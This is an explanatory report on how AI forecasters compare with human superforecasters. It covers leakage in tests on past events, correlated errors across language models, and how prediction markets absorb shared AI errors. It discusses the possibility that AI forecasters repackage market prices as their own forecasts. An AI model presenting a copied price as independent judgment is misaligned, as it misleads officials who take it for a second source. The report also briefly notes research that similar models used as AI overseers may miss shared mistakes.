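The institute had earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment cites this figure and complains that nobody has examined whether the top systems make their own forecasts or repackage market prices. Dominus found nine entries with correlations above 0.99. One anonymous entrant's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price 67% of the time.

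A high correlation with market prices is limited evidence that a forecaster saw them, because any two well-informed forecasters will agree closely when many of the events are almost certain to happen or not to happen. Suppose that the prices on four questions are 2%, 4%, 50% and 97%, and that a forecaster who has never seen them answers 5%, 1%, 40% and 95%. The correlation is 0.993, even though the forecaster disagreed by 10 points on the only uncertain question. Near-exact matches are stronger evidence, but they are also common when the price is, for example, 0.5%, because anyone who reads the news would give about the same probability.

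Even when a forecaster uses a market price, a match between its forecast and the price does not show whether it took the price from the prompt or looked up a newer one. Dominus points out that outside entrants do not publish what their models saw, so a resemblance to the price cannot show how they reached their forecasts. To find out, someone would have to run the same system with and without the price, and only the institute's baseline models have had that test.

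Sometimes an AI forecaster's written reasoning mentions the market. The Financial Times tested one on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and it only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the AI wrote in its explanation for the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The company adds that superforecasters have done better than the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. One such success proves little, because going from 93% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.005 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.135 if it does not.

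### Against professionals whose forecasts are hidden

AI forecasters have much less to copy in FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which meets part of Good Judgment's objection to ForecastBench. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of those three days, without access to the humans' forecasts or comments.

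Metaculus compared the professionals with a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. Choosing them this way meant that a bot could not join the team by being lucky on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score on a question was

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave an event 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots scored −15 if it happened and +29 if it did not. Zero means the teams did equally well.

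| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 41% where the professionals gave 50%. At −1.25, the bots' probability was about 1% lower. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so the improvement may have been more gradual than it looks in the table.

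In spring 2026, the professional team did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions, but the bot team won many of the others by larger margins. The bot team did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though there were few questions of each type. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Specialized procedures also mattered, since the best of Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple search and a single prompt, came 18th.

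In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led every season "by a large margin". The spring results overturned that finding, but they appeared only on September 2, in Wilson's *Spring 2026 FutureEval Analysis* (2026).

The summer season was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Only four professionals beat every bot this time. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots are this accurate.

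This is the best evidence that AI forecasters can match leading humans without copying them. It does not rule out all use of markets, because both the professionals and any bot with a search tool could look for odds on Kalshi or Polymarket for some of these questions.

AI forecasters have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and bots. Preseen's system came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. An AI went on to win the Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times, 2026). De Neufville compares the Cups to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, and a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best humans.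 The Cups are weaker evidence than FutureEval, which keeps the professionals' forecasts hidden and compares both teams on the same questions.

### How tests on past events go wrong

Testing an AI forecaster on future events means waiting months for the outcomes, so developers often run backtests instead. In a backtest, the forecaster answers questions about past events and is supposed to use only information from before a chosen date. A backtest can cover thousands of questions in a day, but it overstates the forecaster's accuracy if the forecaster has any information about the outcomes.

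The model may have learned the outcome in training. Telling it to ignore what it knows does not reliably fix this. Li and colleagues cite research in which models told to forget later events did not behave like models that had never learned of them. Search tools can also reveal the outcome. A search for articles from before March may return a page that its publisher updated in April, or an old story beside a list of current headlines.

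When two forecasters have close scores, a few leaked answers can decide which one comes out ahead. On ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, Bridgewater's system had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. A forecaster exactly as good as the superforecasters would also score 0.108 (0.97 × 0.111) if it found the answers to 3% of the questions and got those perfectly right. Alur and colleagues found leaked information in 1.65% of the Bridgewater system's search results. A leaked page doesn't always reveal the answer, so leaks may not explain the system's lead, but a lead of 0.003 is small enough that they could.

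Li and colleagues treat questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward as new to all their models, but they list one Claude model's training data as running to January 2026. That data could have included some of the answers. Such a leak would inflate the models' scores, so it does not explain why they were weak.

A model with newer training data may have an advantage in tests on past events, even if it never sees an outcome. FutureSearch tests models on saved copies of the web, and found that Claude Opus 5 did well mainly by correctly giving low odds that things would happen before a deadline. A sample of its searches contained no terms that would have seemed relevant only in hindsight. But its training ended closer to the test dates than some rivals' did, so it had more information about the news of the period. This may have helped it search for the right things, and could explain part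 of its lead.

### Distant and unprecedented events

Live tournaments avoid these leaks, but they mostly score questions that resolve soon. All the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved by the end of May. AI forecasters have existed for only a few years, so none has a track record of predicting events ten years ahead. A government planning a power grid or a pension system needs forecasts that reach at least that far.

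The methods that work in tournaments may also work less well on events without precedent. De Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed research. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travels. Such research helps less when there are few past cases and no relevant documents.

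Many AI forecasters also tend to expect no change. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots includes the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for a typical tournament (67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved "no") but bad advice for a field that is changing fast.

The clearest example is AI itself, whose progress Alexander says leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying than a single miss like this, which proves little by itself. However, some experts Alexander mentions do not think there is a special problem.

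A good tournament score also wouldn't show that a forecaster can judge rare disasters. Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening within ten years, and the true chance is 3%. On average, three would happen, but there is about a 19% chance that at most one would, which would make the forecaster look well calibrated. The error would also add only 0.0004 to its expected Brier score, far less than the differences that tournaments can detect. But a health ministry that relied on one of these forecasts to decide how much vaccine to stockpile would be preparing for a third of the real risk.

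## Whether many AI forecasters count as many opinions

Alexander expects hundreds of AI agents to bet on each question, but they would help only to the extent that their errors differ. Copies of one model mostly make the same errors, so adding more of them soon stops helping. Models from different companies make more varied errors. A common measure overstates how similar those errors are, because it counts bad luck that affects every forecaster as a shared mistake.

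### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose N forecasters make errors with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Independent forecasters have ρ = 0, and identical ones have ρ = 1. To get the variance of their average error, add the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

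The average of M independent forecasters would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters,

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.7, ten forecasters count as about 1.4 (10/7.3). As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so no number of forecasters with this correlation can count as more than 1.43.

| Error correlation | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 40 forecasters | Upper limit |
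|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.11 |

If each forecaster is typically off by 20 points, the average of ten independent forecasters is typically off by about 6. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.7, the average of ten is typically off by about 17, and the average of a million is still off by almost 17.

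*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where the same problem arises. A pollster who interviews ten people in one household learns less about a country than one who interviews ten people from different households.

The effective number measures how much averaging helps, not how accurate the average is. Ten forecasters who are each off by 20 points, with ρ = 0.2, have an average that is off by 10.6. Ten who are each off by 10 points, with ρ = 0.9, have an average that is off by 9.5. The second group does better even though it counts as only 1.1 forecasters. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every forecaster overestimates every probability by 10 points, so does their average, and the correlation is unchanged.

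### Copies of one model

The 1.4 figure comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues' *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, which simulated markets of copies of one model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded through Hanson's market-making formula. Each copy started with $100 and saw the current price before trading. It picked an answer, stated its confidence, and bought only if that confidence was higher than the price. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, and each had one true answer and one false one.

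The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and on most questions nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. The market of ten favored the true answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy did so 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Adding traders did not help, as markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all scored between 66% and 70%, and their effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

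Watching the same market price explains little of the correlation between the errors of a model's copies. When copies answered alone, without a market, their errors were still correlated at 0.59 for Llama and between 0.61 and 0.83 for three other small models.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. Developers give the model pairs of answers and adjust it to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The team compared versions of the same models saved before and after this stage.

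| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, small version | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, large version | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model shows the largest increase, but it was barely better than guessing before preference training, and random guesses do not produce correlated errors. The two versions of Tulu 3, from the research institute AllenAI, are better evidence, and they suggest that preference training raises the correlation by about 0.25.

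The large Tulu model became much more accurate as its copies became more alike, so similarity between copies is not necessarily bad for someone who uses only one. The danger is that a user who asks ten copies may mistake their similar answers for confirmation.

Quiz questions are useful for testing causes like this one because each has a settled answer. Errors that two copies share must therefore come from what they learned or how they reason, not from luck. But a quiz cannot measure how correlated AI forecasters' errors are. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions that models tend to pick up from human writing, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, so it may exaggerate how alike models are. The copies also could not search for information, and their stated confidence was 90% to 100% regardless of how often they were right. AI forecasters read recent news, and two copies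 may find different articles, which should make their errors less alike unless both rely on the same misleading article.

### Shared mistakes and shared luck

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models could not search, and the prompt told them to reply with only a number. The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". By the formula, they count as 1.2 forecasters.

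The correlation cannot support that conclusion, because a forecast can miss through bad luck as well as bad judgment. Suppose two forecasters both know that a coin is fair. Each reports a probability near 50%, with a random error of its own that is typically 10 points. If the coin lands heads, both forecasts are about 50 points too low, and if it lands tails, both are about 50 points too high. The coin contributes a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's error, and the individual noise contributes 0.1², or 0.01. The correlation between their errors is therefore

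0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96,

even though neither forecaster's judgment has anything to do with the other's. The formula would count them as barely more than one forecaster. But averaging their forecasts still halves the variance of their judgment errors, the only part that any forecaster could improve.

In an extreme example, *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. When none of the models said "hold", all three said "buy" about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so Zhang counts them as 1.03 independent voters. But models that all say "buy" are right or wrong together, so with this much agreement the correlation could hardly have been lower. The calls do show a shared optimism that persisted when prices fell. The figures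 may overstate it, though, because they leave out every case in which a model said "hold", and more than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were "sell".

Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of how correlated GPT-4o's and Claude's errors were once luck is removed. The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score minus the square of its average error, or bias. GPT-4o's bias was 0.118 and Claude's was 0.071. The covariance of their errors, 0.133, is the correlation between those errors multiplied by the square root of the product of their variances. Luck adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance because both models faced the same outcomes.

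That amount is unknown, but the Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.084 on these questions is a rough guide. The score reflects luck plus any misjudgment by the crowd, and the last row of the table treats all of it as luck.

| | GPT-4o | Claude | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | |
| Variance of errors, after removing bias | 0.169 | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| After also removing luck of 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

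The correlation in judgment is then 0.049 / √(0.085 × 0.072), or about 0.63. That is lower than 0.82 but still high. If every pair of models were this correlated, any number of them would count as at most 1.6 independent forecasters.

This estimate rests on two assumptions. One is that luck is unrelated to the models' misjudgments, which fails if a model learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions as probably affected. Leaving them out gives about 0.67, if the biases were the same on the remaining questions.

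The other assumption is that luck accounts for exactly 0.084. If half of the crowd's score was misjudgment, luck accounts for less and the correlation in judgment rises to 0.76. But the crowd could follow the news while a question was open and the models could not search, so the estimate counts news that both models lacked as a shared mistake. If 0.12 of each model's score came from things it could not have known, the correlation falls to 0.32. The figure of 0.6 is therefore plausible but uncertain, and AI forecasters with good search tools could be well below it.

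Spiro also compares the models with people, whose errors usually have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, according to earlier research. This comparison is unreliable because people share luck too. With luck of 0.084, the errors of two people who made independent judgments, typically off by 20 points, would have a correlation of 0.68.

### What a second model adds

A simple identity avoids the problem of luck. For any group of forecasts,

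squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

The last term is the gain from averaging, and it does not depend on the outcome. If three forecasts are 60%, 65% and 70%, averaging them improves the Brier score by 0.0017 compared with the mean score of the individual forecasts. If they are 40%, 65% and 90%, the gain is 0.042.

By this measure, Spiro's three models were more useful in combination than their correlation suggests. The published scores, biases and correlations imply that GPT-4o and Claude typically gave probabilities about 25 percentage points apart. Averaging the three models' forecasts would have produced a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.175 for a typical model and 0.161 for Claude, the best of them. That is still far worse than the crowd's 0.084.

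The same approach can guide the choice of models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 Metaculus questions to find the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller OpenAI model that they had trained for forecasting, with up to three forecasts from any one model. The best of the 101 possible combinations had two forecasts from the model they had trained and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

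Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but excluding it lowered the team's score the most. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the AI forecasting company Mantic, chose the best team using the same questions on which they scored it, so the reported gains are probably too high.

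### Whether better models err more alike

Tests on questions with known answers suggest that AI models often make the same mistakes, even though competition might be expected to make them more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers and models picked wrong ones at random, this would happen a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

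Accurate models often agree because they are often right, so their rate of agreement can make them seem more similar than they are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for this and still finds that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The paper mainly warns about using AI models to check other AI models, since a checker may miss mistakes it would make itself.

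These findings probably apply to forecasting in part. Models trained on much the same text may share a false belief about how often ceasefires collapse. But neither paper tested forecasts, and the same trend would be hard to detect in forecasting errors, because a rising correlation could also mean that forecasters are improving. As they improve, their own misjudgments shrink, and luck in the outcome, which affects them all, makes up more of the remaining error. In the coin example, the correlation between independent forecasters' errors is 0.74 if they are typically off by 30 points and 0.96 if they are typically off by 10.

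Agreement between forecasts is ambiguous in the same way. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that more accurate AI forecasts are closer to combined human forecasts. This would happen if AI forecasters had learned human mistakes, or if both were getting closer to the truth.

A Metaculus survey of people who built bots for its spring 2026 tournament gives more direct evidence that successful AI forecasters rely on the same models. The ten best-placed respondents all used a recent model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Many also used other models, so their bots were not copies of each other, but all ten teams, working separately, had come to depend partly on OpenAI.

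### How many bots are worth combining

Metaculus also tested how the size of a bot team affected its score against the professional forecasters. The best bot alone scored −4.51, where zero would mean a tie. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four did best, but the differences among these small teams could be due to chance. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and leveled off at around fifty bots.

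The formula predicts that most of the gain from adding forecasters comes early, whatever their correlation. Going from one forecaster to an unlimited number reduces the variance by (1 − ρ)σ², and a team of N achieves a share 1 − 1/N of that reduction. Two forecasters get half of it, four get three-quarters, and ten get 90%. Even fully independent bots would therefore show only small gains after the tenth, so small gains there don't show that these bots were too alike for more of them to help. The correlation determines the size of the total gain, and here the gain was about 2.5 points.

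Correlation cannot explain why larger teams did worse either, because adding an equally good forecaster never increases the expected error of the average, however similar it is to the others. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new member tended to be weaker than those before it, which is probably why larger teams did worse. A fairer test of team size would add bots of equal skill.

Peng and colleagues found a similar limit in ForecastBench data. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether a combination of weaker forecasters could match the strongest in each group. With weights learned from past questions, at least one pair matched the strongest forecaster in 11 groups. The count was 12 groups for teams of three, and 11 for teams of four and for teams of five.

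The headline result overstates what a user could expect, because each group offered about 70 pairs on average and only the best had to succeed. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched the strongest forecaster when their forecasts were combined with learned weights, and 6% did when they were simply averaged. So someone who picked two weaker forecasters without knowing how they would score would usually have done better with the strongest forecaster alone.

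### Mistakes that people share

Human forecasters also make correlated errors, because they read the same newspapers, learn the same rules of thumb and see each other's forecasts. For example, Alexander describes how forecasters underestimated AI progress year after year. If their errors had been independent, some would have expected too much and others too little, and the average would have been about right. Since the average of many experienced forecasters was repeatedly too low, most of them must have erred in the same direction. AI forecasters also expected too little progress, so consulting them would not have corrected the error.

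Models may have learned some of these shared mistakes from people. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) found that the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people on 31 questions. The models also showed a human-like tendency to favor "yes". All three of Spiro's models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

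Spiro also compared human and AI biases by topic. On technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points on average, and so did the models. Across five topics, human and AI biases had a correlation of 0.87 on questions that resolved before the release and −0.28 on later ones. One would expect the opposite change if people had started copying AI.

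These figures are weak evidence because they cover only five topics, and the crowd's earlier technology figure rests on 16 questions. Shared luck could also produce both results without any learning or copying. If several new technologies happened to arrive late, everyone who forecast them would look too optimistic. Most of the questions date from before ChatGPT, so luck would tend to make the AI biases match the earlier human biases rather than the later ones.

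The forecasts in a human crowd could also become less diverse if people take them from AI. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes how an AI assistant might lead many people to similar numbers, which would make averaging their forecasts less helpful. The assistant may still be worth using, because it can make each person more accurate.

Spiro looked for signs of this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, comparing the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first from February 2023 onward. The crowd had moved toward the AI models' answers, but this could have been because it was moving toward the truth and the models were partly right. After adjusting for the eventual outcomes, Spiro found that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way to the models' answers. If the crowd started at 30% and the models' answer was 70%, that is a change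 of about one percentage point.

The effect was not statistically significant, but a study of this size would detect a true effect as large as the estimate only 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so a modest influence is still possible. A bigger problem is that the answers came from models that Spiro queried in 2025, which nobody on Metaculus could have consulted in February 2023. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much today's AI forecasters influence people.

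AI agents may also follow one another more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared them with people in a 2006 experiment, in which participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. Agents that saw other agents' recommendations moved further from their independent choices than people did. By one statistical measure, the shift was about nine times as large under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that reason before answering moved much less than other models. The human and AI experiments used different materials and tasks, and neither involved forecasting, so the ratios are only a rough guide. But AI traders see a price that reflects other traders' opinions, so they could follow the crowd in a similar way.

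### Ways to make AI forecasters differ

The most obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. In Begin and colleagues' quiz, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. At those correlations, ten copies of one model count as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families count as 2.2. Even an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.40 would count as no more than 2.5.

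A different model is also worth adding only if it is good enough. Suppose the better of two forecasters has a typical judgment error of 1 and the other has a typical error of k. Their plain average has variance (1 + k² + 2ρk)/4, so it beats the better forecaster only if

k² + 2ρk < 3.

An equal-weight average of two forecasters is more accurate than the better one alone only if the weaker one's typical error is not too much larger. If their errors are independent, it can be up to 73% larger. The limit falls to 46% when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and to 17% when it is 0.7. When models are similar, adding a noticeably weaker one is therefore likely to make the forecast worse.

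That may be what happened in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested how well models and people could rank business ventures by their later success. Combined forecasts were generally no better than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model. One pair of models did slightly better, but adding weaker forecasters usually made the ranking worse. Combining the best model with the best human did not help either.

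Learned weights can reduce this problem by giving weak forecasters less influence. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models forecast questions from Manifold, a play-money market, without search tools. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training had ended, their plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A weighted combination, fitted to older questions, scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's accuracy had little effect on its weight.

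Caution may explain part of the improvement, so this result may support diversity less strongly than it appears to. Douven also found that a simple formula using the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243. That formula cannot give a probability below 27% or above 73%. For models that know little about the events, just staying near 50% is a large improvement.

A cheaper option is to give copies of one model different roles. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama roles such as skeptic and domain expert. The error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and the effective number rose from 1.6 to about 2. The market's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, which could be chance. Making the copies' answers more random lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy fell to 66%. Because added mistakes can also lower the correlation, a user should check that the combined forecast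 has improved.

Forecasters can also read different sources. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave several copies of a model the most relevant documents on a question and divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged arguments and cited the documents behind them, but did not reveal their probabilities. Once one copy cited a document, the others could read it. The system averaged their final forecasts and adjusted the result to correct for overconfidence.

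In one example, copies given the same documents all relied on the same misleading document and settled on a bad forecast, with a Brier score of 0.46. When the copies had different documents, one copy kept an independent view and persuaded the others, which improved the score to 0.07. Across 250 Polymarket questions, the system's Brier score was 13% better than the best alternative's, and on 231 questions from another test it was 18% better. Li, Tao and colleagues had tuned the final adjustment on the Polymarket questions, so the second result is stronger evidence. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every copy received all the documents.

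The gain did not depend much on how the documents were divided. In a simplified model, cutting the share of documents that all copies receive from 70% to 30% lowers the error correlation from 0.84 to 0.16. But the actual Brier scores were about the same at both levels, probably because the copies pass on the important documents during the discussion. The gain seems to come from having at least one copy read each document before hearing what the others think.

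Discussion may do little for copies of a model that start with the same information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving the copies different search tools could be an easy way to vary their evidence. In Metaculus's spring tournament, eleven bots used the same model with different search setups and scored about equally well, so spreading a panel across several search providers should not lower its accuracy much. But it would help little if the providers all returned the same few articles.

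A ministry or hedge fund that runs its own panel of AI forecasters can use all these methods, but nobody can arrange them for a whole market, where each trader chooses a model separately. Traders may prefer the most accurate model even if everyone else uses it, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring firms did. Begin and colleagues suggest that trading platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider disclosing which models traders use. Disclosure would at least show how much of the money depends on one model. The effective number would be harder to interpret. If a platform calculated it from forecasting errors without removing luck, even excellent and independent forecasters would look like copies of each other.

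## Whether other traders correct errors that AI forecasters share

When AI forecasters push a market price the wrong way, anyone who knows better can profit by betting against them. Traders correct many prices for this reason. But the profit can be small compared with the cost of finding the error and waiting for the outcome, so a price may stay wrong even when somebody knows it is wrong.

### What a correction earns

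Take a market that runs on Hanson's formula with b = 100. AI traders have pushed the price of "yes" to 0.80, and the true chance is 0.60. A trader who knows this buys "no" until the price of "yes" falls to 0.60. The odds, p/(1 − p), have to fall from 4 to 1.5, which takes

100 × ln(4 / 1.5) ≈ 98 contracts,

and these cost 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.6), or about $29. If the event does not happen, the trader collects $98, a profit of $69. If it does happen, the trader loses the $29. The expected gain is 0.4 × 69 − 0.6 × 29, or about $10.

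Most of this gain comes from the first half of the correction. Moving the price from 0.80 to 0.70 costs about $13 and adds $8 to the expected gain. Moving it further to 0.60 costs another $15 and adds only $2, so traders have little reason to correct small errors.

The trader in this example will probably lose the bet despite being right about the odds. A bias that AI forecasters share across many questions is safer to exploit, because the trader can spread the risk. Over 100 such markets on unrelated events, the trader's expected gain is about $1,050, and the chance of losing money overall is under 2%.

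Something like this may already have happened on Kalshi. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI could not repeat this because it had already taken the easy profits and similar AIs were competing for the rest. This is a company's account of its own success, but it fits the idea that traders quickly remove large, repeated errors.

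Arbitrage programs would not correct the error in the example, because "yes" at 80 cents and "no" at 20 cents add up to $1. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* reports that politics markets were the most popular for arbitrage, so heavy automated trading in a political market is not evidence that anyone has checked the forecast.

### Why a correction stops short

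A fee of 2 cents per contract would cut the expected gain from about $10.50 to $8.60, and the trader would stop when the price reached 0.62. Paying for research, at the $8 FutureSearch charged for a forecast, would leave almost nothing. The trader may also have to research many questions to find one bad price: if one in ten is this far off, finding it costs $80 on average. In a market with b = 10,000, the same error is worth about $1,050 before fees, which far exceeds the cost of the research. Errors should therefore last longest in small markets, which include most of those that could inform a decision.

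Traders also have less reason to correct an error when the market takes years to resolve. In the example, a "no" contract pays 40 cents on average, but only when the market resolves. If the trader can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, 40 cents in five years is worth about 33 cents today, so the trader stops buying when "no" reaches about 33 cents.

| Time until resolution | Price of "yes" at which the trader stops |
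|---|---|
| A few days | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 0.63 |
| 5 years | 0.67 |
| 10 years | 0.73 |

Other traders have especially little incentive to correct errors near 0% or 100%. If the true chance is 0.97 and AI traders have pushed the price down to 0.90, a trader must spend about $120 to restore it to 0.97, for an expected gain of under $4. The same $120 would earn as much in nine months in a savings account at 4%. Language models tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so AI forecasters may well share these errors.

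Real prices show a similar pattern. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a 2013 analysis of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, which found that prices for distant events were 4.7 to 10.9 points too close to 50%. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which should reduce the problem. Too few long markets have resolved since then to measure the effect, so Maresca simulated it with language models as traders. When the event was two years away, the simulated traders put 17% of their wealth into the market without interest and 62% with interest. Interest also removed about 83% of the accuracy loss that the delay caused.

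That loss was small to begin with, at 0.72 percentage points. Language models may trade more rationally than people do, so the simulation is better evidence that interest helps than that the problem is minor.

The trader also needs enough money to keep correcting the price. After the trader brings it down to 0.60, AI traders that still estimate 0.80 will buy "yes" until the price returns to 0.80. This costs them about $69 each time, and the trader has to spend another $29 to reverse it. The AI traders lose $10 on average in every round, but no one is paid until the event resolves, so until then the side that still has money to trade sets the price.

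Finally, no real trader knows that the true chance is 0.60. A price of 0.80 could mean that other people know something the trader has missed. A trader who gives the price as much weight as their own estimate of 0.60 will settle on 0.70, stop trading when the price reaches that level, and expect to gain less than $3. Field evidence suggests that corrections can be slow. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers randomly shifted prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later.

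### Who pays for the research

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that a market price cannot reflect all available information if information costs money. If it did, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who read the price for free. Nobody would pay, and the price would stop reflecting new information. Prices therefore have to be wrong often enough, and by enough, for traders to profit from correcting them.

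In the example, with b = 100 and a true chance of 0.60, an error can push the price to about 0.78 before the expected profit from correcting it covers $8 of research. With b = 10,000, the price only has to reach 0.62.

An AI forecaster that mostly follows the price benefits from other people's research without adding any. Most entrants on ForecastBench would have done at least as well by copying the price they were shown. Copying is accurate as long as other people do the research, but it also repeats the price when the price is wrong. An official who sees 80% on Polymarket and 79% from a chatbot may think two sources agree, when the chatbot has only looked up the market price.

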